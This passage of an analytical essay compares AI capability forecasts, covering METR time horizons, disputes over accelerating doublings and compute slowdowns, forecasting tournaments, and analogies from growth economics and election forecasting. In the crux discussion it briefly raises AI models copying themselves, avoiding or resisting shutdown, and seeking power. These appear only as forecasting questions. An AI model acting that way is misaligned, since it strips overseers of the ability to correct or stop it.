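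METR published a further update in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, which requires judgement, its staff considered none of the results useful. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that on real tasks inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. So forecasters have to choose which kind of task to extrapolate from, as well as which years.

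### Whether doublings speed up

All three dates in the table assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. METR prefers this exponential trend because it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date) in METR's original study of models released up to March 2025. METR rejects curves that level off because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

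*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's newer data, which begin in 2023: an exponential, two that allow growth to accelerate, and one with a ceiling. All four fit about equally well. On average, the exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and the two accelerating curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028. The exponential reaches a 125-year horizon in July 2032, and the accelerating curves reach it in December 2029 and June 2030. The curve with a ceiling almost never reaches either horizon.

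Someone who works on METR's estimates objected in the comments that some of these shapes wouldn't fit the data going back to 2019. The analyst then added the older data and found much the same result, except that the trend bends about where the newer data begin. No single smooth curve fits that bend well. Whether the older models belong in the comparison depends on whether the same process has produced the trend since 2019, which is one of the things forecasters disagree about.

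The best-known dispute over acceleration concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues (2025) in which AI models automate AI research within a few years. Part of the forecast behind it allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take 10% less time than the one before. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a pseudonymous critic, titotal, objected that neither the data nor the arguments offered justified this growth curve, and that the curve largely determined the result.

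If the first doubling of the time horizon takes T days and each later one takes 10% less, then n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 days. This total approaches 10T as n grows, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T days. That limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so with the same T, an AI model that could manage only 12-minute tasks would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could manage 12-hour tasks.

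The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling of 131 days. The last column is 125 working years.

| Each doubling takes | 2,000 hours | 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | autumn 2029 | mid-2036 |
| as long as the last | autumn 2028 | early 2031 |
| 10% less time than the last | early 2028 | late 2028 |

In the last row the horizon becomes infinite in the autumn of 2029, before it has even reached 2,000 hours in the first.

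The *AI 2027* forecasters accepted some of titotal's technical corrections but defended acceleration. They argued that someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, so later doublings may require fewer new abilities than earlier ones. They also argued that if AI models eventually match people on projects of every length, their horizon must become unlimited at some finite date, which can't happen with steady doubling. This is a good reason to give acceleration some weight, but it doesn't show whether acceleration has begun or whether each doubling should take 10% or 2% less time than the last, which greatly affects the forecast date.

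The group's newer model, from December 2025, ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar, and includes a factor for how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last. If the factor is below 1, each doubling needs a smaller increase in effective compute, and a finite amount is enough for an unlimited horizon. If it is above 1, each doubling needs a larger increase, and the forecast dates move later. The table understates how far the dates move in such a model, because AI models that become capable sooner also speed up the research that produces the next ones. The new design is an improvement because a slowdown in compute now moves the forecast dates later, but the factor is still based mostly on judgement.

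### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the observation that horizons and compute have both grown at steady exponential rates. Their model has two parts:

growth of horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

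The second equation follows from assuming that ideas get harder to find. A fixed amount of experimental compute then produces smaller and smaller percentage improvements, so steady progress requires steadily growing compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the horizon grows at k(1 + r)g, so halving g halves the horizon's growth rate.

This is a bigger slowdown than either A or B expects, since they predict 60% and 90% of the normal gain. Yet Whitfill and colleagues attribute much of past progress to algorithms. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, and Tadepalli takes from their work that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in horizons. If that 46% continued regardless of compute, halving compute growth would leave 27% + 46% = 73% of the normal pace. In Whitfill and colleagues' model it leaves 50%, because algorithmic progress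 also comes from compute. On A and B's scale, those are gains of about 11 and 7.5 points. Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much algorithms and compute each contributed to past progress and still disagree about the effect of a compute slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

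They tested one implication of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. When algorithms stay fixed, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did over about four powers of ten, but levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling off is real, the forecast delays grow, and a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. They acknowledge that other models could imply the same straight line. The test checks only the first equation and doesn't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute.

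That second assumption is the weakest part of the model. The model treats research labour as irrelevant, so it rules out a software-only explosion from the start. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only slightly. With estimates of their effect from OpenAI, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could matter much more if their numbers grew much faster than a human staff can.

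Some recent evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the reason, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. If this is right, progress can speed up without compute growing faster, contrary to the proportional model. It also counts against an elasticity near zero, at which extra labour would achieve almost nothing by itself. However, the finding covers one company and may exaggerate real improvement, because the tasks are easy to check.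 Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the finding.

### What would separate the specifications

The most useful missing data for the dispute about labour and compute are each firm's actual research compute in each year. The firms have these figures, which would let Whitfill and Wu drop the assumption that makes their second estimate so fragile. Randomised trials, which they plan, would be better still. A laboratory could randomly assign research teams to get more compute, more AI assistance, both or neither. If the inputs are strong complements, adding either one alone should help little, while adding both should help a lot. The laboratory could also record how often results from small experiments hold up in large models. If AI models become much better than people at learning from small experiments, compute may cease to be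 a bottleneck even if experiments and labour are complements.

New horizon measurements can quickly distinguish between some trends. One year after Opus 4.6, the horizon would be about 44 hours if the trend since 2019 continues and about 209 hours if the trend since 2024 does. METR (2026) says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so it should be able to tell the two apart if it has enough tasks of that length.

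Acceleration is much harder to detect. If the first doubling takes 131 days, steady growth gives 83 hours after one year, and growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before gives 103. Given METR's usual error, a measurement of exactly 103 hours would be only about 1.2 times as likely under acceleration as under steady growth. After two years the predictions are about 575 and 2,600 hours, a gap too large for that error alone to explain. But by then, if growth is accelerating, AI models would be only a few months from being able to do a project that takes a person a working lifetime.

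A year of slower compute growth would test the proportional model only if analysts also knew how much of the research AI models had done. Suppose compute growth halved and horizons kept growing at their old rate. Algorithmic progress may never have depended much on compute, as B believes, or it may have depended on compute until AI models doing research made up for the shortage. To tell these explanations apart, analysts would need to compare laboratories that faced the same slowdown but used AI in their research to different degrees.

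## Whether forecasters converge when they share evidence and arguments

Telling these specifications apart could take years of new data. On the convergence view, forecasters don't have to wait for that data, because they can share their reasoning now. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagree about AI and given them weeks or months to persuade one another.

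### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that gave participants incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Without the second incentive, they could have kept their best arguments to themselves.

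Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that AI experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments without materially changing each other's forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Karger and colleagues would find the lack of convergence puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less so if people were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions so distant that they had little fear of embarrassment. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.

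The overestimates are the better evidence of bias, because someone can hold an unusual prior and still guess correctly what other people think. The contrast between short-run and long-run forecasts can arise without bias, because forecasters like A and B can agree about every normal year and disagree only about conditions that the record doesn't cover.

Some readers blamed the tournament itself. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not heard the arguments about AI before, and that two months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning.

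### Eight weeks in search of a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that was partly meant to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, met eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. They discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

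The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's views on the catastrophe question. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

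| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the groups' median probabilities fell by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but it shrank by only 8% when measured as odds on a logarithmic scale. The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 208 times at the end. Both groups' means fell, so the groups did not approach each other from both sides. At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic.

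Much of the change in forecasts also had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, which they could have learned without taking part. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

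Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Most people on both sides said they were satisfied with their opponents, though a few complained that the other side had misread them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

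The choice of participants is a bigger limitation. The organisers recruited sceptics from people who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament, so four months of argument had already failed to persuade them. Forecasters chosen at random might well move further. Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

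### Why the cruxes closed so little of the gap

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI models had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

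Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 20% chance of such a finding. If it comes, they will move to 45% and 4.2%. If it doesn't, they will move to 20% and 0.2%. The expected gap is then

0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24 points

which is exactly the gap they have now. This follows from the martingale rule. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, and the one with the higher probability always stays higher, no question can be expected to bring them closer in percentage points.

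A crux is therefore useful when the two sides expect different answers. Suppose the sceptic sees only a 5% chance of the finding, and would move their forecast to 10.5% if it came and to 0.5% if it didn't. The concerned participant would now expect a gap of 22.5 points, and the sceptic would expect one of about 20. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the related point that if a single question could greatly reduce people's disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

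The two groups also looked for different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments. They wanted to know about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI models seeking power, and said they would change their forecasts if someone demonstrated the danger.

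Forecasters who agree on a crux can still interpret it differently. If the question is whether an AI model will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a model defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that only technically fits the wording. They would then update differently on the same "yes". Acemoglu and colleagues described this problem in terms of signals of uncertain meaning, and more precise questions can reduce it.

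### What carries over to compute, data and algorithms

Both projects studied risk, not how much compute, data or algorithms contribute to progress, and participants' views on risk depended only partly on how fast they expected AI to improve. Both groups in the collaboration thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. The groups disagreed more about whether AI models would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

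The two groups did disagree about speed on one question, which was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Different accounts of what drives progress could explain some of that 405-year gap, but nobody asked the participants for such accounts.

A and B are more likely to reach agreement than these groups were. They expect different results from the slowdown year, they would learn the result as soon as that year ended, and neither starts with a probability near zero. A sceptic at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, so they can't expect any crux to be very informative.

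The differences in outlook probably carry over. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans reached their continents, and was more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. Someone who distrusts such arguments may also doubt a software-only intelligence explosion, whatever the best estimate of the elasticity between compute and labour. A and B could share every fact they have about training runs and still differ in this way.

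The tournament questions that came closest to the drivers supplied inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a model that uses scaling laws to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch AI's default inputs, which extrapolate past trends, give a median arrival year of 2036. But forecasting an input is different from judging its effect, so A and B could give identical forecasts of compute growth for every year to 2050 and still disagree about what that growth would achieve.

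METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey with a more promising design, asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would speed up, given several hypothetical test results. A survey would test the dispute between A and B directly if it asked the same people for forecasts under normal and halved compute growth, before and after they compared reasons.

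### Who was right in the short run

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
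| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How strongly these four results favour the experts depends on how independent they are. If we treat each group as one forecaster and the results as independent, multiplying the likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as one event, the ratio is closer to 2 or 4 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to between 67% and 80% in the experts' favour.

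Over all 38 questions, the experts had no such advantage, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters from either group failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

The Institute also compared people's accuracy with their views on long-run risk and found correlations close to zero, so track records didn't help show whom to trust about 2100. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, though, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and it is hard to tell good forecasters from ordinary ones very well by their answers to such questions. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom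 will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 covers a different group, 421 respondents who came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of the AI Digest, which ran the survey. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts on benchmarks were fairly good.

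| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

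Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that the two expectations need not go together. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that such machines are decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, if they think the scores are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. The difference in forecasts suggests that the groups disagreed at least partly about the speed of progress itself, which can be tested within a single year.

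The two groups' forecasts for 2025 were about equally accurate. The later-date group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results therefore gave an observer little reason to change their view of which group was more likely to be right.

The survey also shows that forecasters can appear to share data when they don't. OpenAI's o3 raised the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%, but the organisers added the new figure several weeks after the survey opened. Some respondents still reasoned from the old score of 55%. Some of the spread in the forecasts would have disappeared if everyone had started from the same number.

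### Moving together and moving closer

News and other people's opinions should affect forecasters differently. Two Bayesians who see the same news and agree on what it means revise their forecasts in the same direction. If they learn only each other's opinions, they should usually move towards each other. You can't tell from a group's revised forecast which of these happened, but comparing groups can help.

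Older surveys are a poor guide to whether forecasters converge because each questioned different people. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher's date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. They leave open whether researchers had genuinely updated their views or were following the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit can't be the whole explanation, since 2061 was more than 40 years away when the earlier survey came out.

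The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. The Institute reports these average levels for people who answered both times.

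| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

On average, all the groups moved in the same direction, as they would after seeing the same news. The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 because the superforecasters moved about twice as far. The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, but members of the public may follow AI less closely, in which case they didn't share the evidence. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

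We can't tell how much the superforecasters learned from the experts and how much from the AI models' results. The Institute publishes the panel's results, so the superforecasters could have read the experts' forecasts between the two surveys. But they also had more to correct, because superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had in the 2022 tournament. They expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. By 2026 the panel's superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates for AGI than its experts did. The people and the questions are different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but AI results seem to have moved superforecasters more than the tournament's four months of argument did.

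Those AGI dates assume that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Under that assumption, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Taking the experts' medians as one person's forecast, the chance of such agreement by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The dates also depend on panelists' judgement, which may lag behind what AI models can do. Critics found an error in how the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reported an earlier question that also depended on panelists' later judgement, and the Institute corrected it.

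Recent results suggest that the panel's forecasts still lag behind AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a survey from late 2025, reports that benchmark performance had already outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. On May 8, before the 2026 survey had closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

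People who already expected rapid progress have moved in the same direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* forecasters, reports that their timelines had become slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident, mainly because they had better evidence and a better model. Their forecast is for an "Automated Coder", a system so useful for programming that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. This is a much narrower event than the panel's AGI, so a change in the gap between the two dates wouldn't show whether the two groups were converging.

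Definitions explain some disagreements about dates and make others more puzzling.

| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents, survey for 2025 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers, apparently including physical tasks | 2030 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
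| Concerned group, 2023 | AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | The same | 2450 |

The AI Digest respondents gave an earlier date than the panel, even though they were asked about an achievement that is harder in most respects. They might have given a still earlier date for the panel's question, so the different definitions are more likely to have narrowed the gap between the two dates than to have caused it. Self-selection is a better explanation, because people who read a newsletter about rapid AI progress are more likely to expect such progress.

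### The patterns that each position predicts

If the convergence view described how forecasters actually behave, sharing reasons would close much of the gap between them before any new data arrived. That didn't happen in either of the Institute's projects, although both gave participants far more time and help than an ordinary public debate does. A defender of the view can therefore no longer claim that people disagree mainly because they haven't heard each other out, though they can still argue that the participants should have converged.

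Permissivists expect forecasters to understand each other without agreeing, to disagree least where the record is informative, and to revise their forecasts in the same direction when new evidence arrives. The results mostly fit. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, the concerned and the sceptics could state each other's arguments, and the panel's groups all revised upwards. But these results are also compatible with bias that mostly affects forecasts nobody can check for decades, so they don't show that the disagreement was reasonable.

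Forecasters who give weight to rival accounts should produce wide forecasts that differ little from each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. For comparison, the difference between A and B would make up 56% of the variation if each published a forecast from their own account alone, and 20% if each published a mixture with their own weights. The comparison is rough because the panel answers many kinds of question, but it doesn't suggest that experts are giving much weight to one another's accounts. They might gain from doing so. In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, although it didn't beat simple trend extrapolation.

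Bias should show up most clearly when a group's predictions fail, since biased forecasters can explain a failure away. The superforecasters on the panel revised their forecasts further than the experts did, in the direction that corrected the error of the tournament's superforecasters. This counts against stubbornness as the main explanation for their caution about AI. The strongest evidence of bias is that the people most worried about AI overestimated how many others shared their long-run fears, though misjudging other people's beliefs is different from misjudging AI.

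## What happened in other fields with few cases and many candidate causes

The record of AI forecasting is too short to show whether disagreements like these eventually end. Researchers in some other fields have worked with few cases and many possible causes for much longer. Economists still argue about why some countries grow faster than others, and election forecasters still argue about how much the economy affects results. Climate scientists took four decades to narrow their main disagreement. In some experiments, dozens of teams separately analysed the same dataset, so differences in data could not explain why they disagreed.

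### Sixty-seven explanations for 88 countries

Economists have proposed more causes of economic growth than there are countries, so nobody can run a single regression that includes them all. For years, researchers tested a few causes at a time, chose different ones and reached different conclusions. In 1992 Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a strict test. They counted a cause as fragile if its estimated effect could be positive or negative depending on which other causes they included, and few or no causes passed.

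Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, objected that this test lets any one regression veto a cause, however badly that regression fits. They used a form of Bayesian model averaging instead. Their data covered 88 countries from 1960 to 1996 and 67 candidate causes. When they put all 67 into one regression, only one was statistically significant, even at the lenient 10% level. There are 2⁶⁷ ways to choose from 67 causes, or about 148 billion billion, so they sampled some 89 million regressions and weighted each one as follows:

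weight ∝ prior probability × N^(−k/2) × SSE^(−N/2)

N is the number of countries, k is the number of causes in the regression, and SSE is the sum of its squared errors. A regression scores higher if it fits the data well and lower if it includes more causes. Sala-i-Martin and colleagues expected about seven causes to matter, so they gave each of the 67 candidates a starting probability of 7/67, or about 10%. The data raised that probability for 18 candidates and lowered it for the other 49. The researchers called their conclusions "striking and surprisingly clear".

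Ciccone and Jarociński (2010), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated the analysis with later versions of the same income data, the Penn World Table. The revisions were small (growth rates in versions 6.1 and 6.2 have a correlation of 93.5%), but the probability that a given cause belongs in the explanation often changed completely.

| Candidate cause | Version 6.0 | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 |
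|---|---|---|---|
| Income in 1960 | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Primary schooling in 1960 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Price of investment goods | 77% | 98% | 2% |
| Share of land in the tropics | 57% | 70% | 5% |
| Malaria in the 1960s | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| Fertility in the 1960s | 3% | 12% | 91% |

Ten causes had a probability above 50% in version 6.1 or 6.2, and the revision changed eight of those probabilities by more than 40 percentage points. Grouping the causes into broad theories didn't help much, since the probability for the geography and trade group fell from 89% to 27%.

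The instability comes from the last term of the formula. With 88 countries, the method raises the squared errors to the power −44, so a cause that reduces them by 1.5% in every regression becomes nearly twice as probable relative to the others. Ciccone and Jarociński show this with regressions that each contain only one cause. In version 6.1, the best cause explains 33% of the variation in growth and gets a probability of 84%, while the sixth best explains 25% and gets 0.6%. A slightly different set of income estimates can therefore change which cause comes first.

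Some of the instability has other sources, including a change in the countries covered. Version 6.1 covers 84 of the original countries and version 6.2 only 79. A reply, *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, finds that the results are more stable when analysts compare the same countries, and attributes much of the remaining variation to the particular way the averaging was set up. But Ciccone and Jarociński also made 30 artificial datasets by adding small random errors to the growth rates while keeping the countries the same. Nearly half of the 67 causes passed Sala-i-Martin and colleagues' test in some of these datasets and failed it in others.

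In this field, more data of the same kind did little to reduce disagreement, and better data of that kind reversed conclusions that had looked firm. One result that did last is that poorer countries tend to grow faster than richer ones, other things being equal. Even schooling, which had looked just as secure, had a probability of at most 10% when Ciccone and Jarociński studied growth from 1975 instead of 1960. *The Rise and Fall of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (Durlauf 2009) argues that early readings of such regressions greatly exaggerated the support for new theories of growth, though the regressions remain useful for finding patterns that a good theory should explain.

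Someone who averaged over explanations of AI progress could easily make the same mistake. An analyst who treated 200 AI models as 200 independent cases would raise the squared errors to the power −100. If those models carry only as much information as five independent ones, the power should be about −2.5. A driver that reduces the squared errors by 1.5% would then become 1.04 times as probable relative to its rivals, instead of 4.5 times. The AI data probably also contain worse errors than the Penn World Table, because so many compute figures are missing.

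AI researchers have one great advantage over growth economists, who can't rerun South Korea's history with fewer primary schools. A research group can train a small model again with old data or an old design.

### Forecasts of US presidential elections

The US held only 19 presidential elections from 1948 to 2020, but forecasters can choose among many predictors, including economic growth, incomes, inflation, unemployment and the president's popularity. They call these economic and political conditions "fundamentals". Most forecasters combine them with polls, shifting weight from fundamentals to polls as the vote approaches.

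In July 2024, while Joe Biden trailed in the polls, FiveThirtyEight's forecast still had the race about even, but The Economist's had Donald Trump as the clear favourite. FiveThirtyEight gave more weight to fundamentals. A hypothetical example shows how much that choice can matter in a close race. Suppose a forecast based on fundamentals alone would give the president's party 51% of the two-party vote, and one based on polls alone would give it 48.5%. A forecaster who gives fundamentals 60% of the weight expects 50.0%, and one who gives them 20% expects 49.0%. If forecasts typically miss by 3 points, the first forecaster gives the party a 50% chance of winning the popular vote and the second gives it 37%.

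Forecasters also disagreed about how far to trust the polls. Someone who uses today's polling average as a forecast assumes that opinion won't change before the election and that the last polls will be right (*Polling averages and political forecasts*, 2024). According to *What's gonna happen between now and November 5?* (2024), a key difference between forecasts is how much they allow for these two kinds of error. In the last 70 days of the campaign, the polls moved by about 3 points in 1988 and about 9 in 1976. In late August 2024, Kamala Harris had about 51.5% of the two-party vote in the polls. Her chance of winning the popular vote was 77% if the typical error from both sources combined was 2 points, but 63% if it was 4.5 points.

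How much a forecaster should allow for shifts in the polls depends on which past elections are relevant. According to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024), polls had been very steady in the last several campaigns, but large swings were common in earlier decades. A forecaster who considers only recent campaigns will be more confident than one who goes back to the 1970s. AI forecasters face the same choice when they decide whether to measure the trend in time horizons from 2019 or from 2024.

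By election day most of these differences had stopped mattering. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) reports that Nate Silver gave each candidate exactly a 50% chance and that the polling site Real Clear Politics predicted a tie in the popular vote. The forecasts converged because late polls are much better evidence than anything available in July. But the forecasters hadn't settled how much fundamentals matter, and Trump's victory couldn't settle it either, because a forecaster who gives both candidates 50% assigns the same probability to the result whoever wins.

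Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, studied how long it would take to find out which forecasters' probabilities are reliable. Grimmer wrote in an article republished by The Independent (Uganda) that it could take decades, centuries or even millennia, even under assumptions very favourable to forecasters.

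A simple calculation gives waits of the same order. Suppose the favourite has the same chance of winning in every election, and a good forecaster states that chance correctly while a poor one always says 50%. The table shows how many elections it would take, on average, for the evidence to favour the good forecaster by 20 to 1.

| True chance of the favourite | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
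| 80% | 16 | about 60 |
| 60% | 150 | about 600 |
| 55% | 600 | about 2,400 |

Each election also produces 50 state results, but these add much less evidence than 50 independent results would, because polls tend to be wrong in the same direction in many states at once. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the errors in any two states, 50 results carry about as much information as two independent ones. Researchers can also study races for other offices. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) gathers monthly forecasts of races for president, senator and governor from 2004 to 2022. This gives many more races, though those held in the same year share some polling errors.

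Forecasters A and B are in a better position than election forecasters in one respect, because a capability index gives a number, while a forecast of who will win an election is tested only against a yes or no. One clear slowdown year could favour B's account by more than 12 to 1. A single election in which the favourite has a 60% chance multiplies the odds in favour of the good forecaster by a geometric average of only about 1.02. Election forecasters are better off in another respect, because polls measure something very close to the final result and become more accurate as the date approaches. AI forecasters have nothing like a late poll for 2040, and if companies and governments have to act on their forecasts now, they can't wait for similar evidence to settle their disagreement.

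### Four decades of work on climate sensitivity

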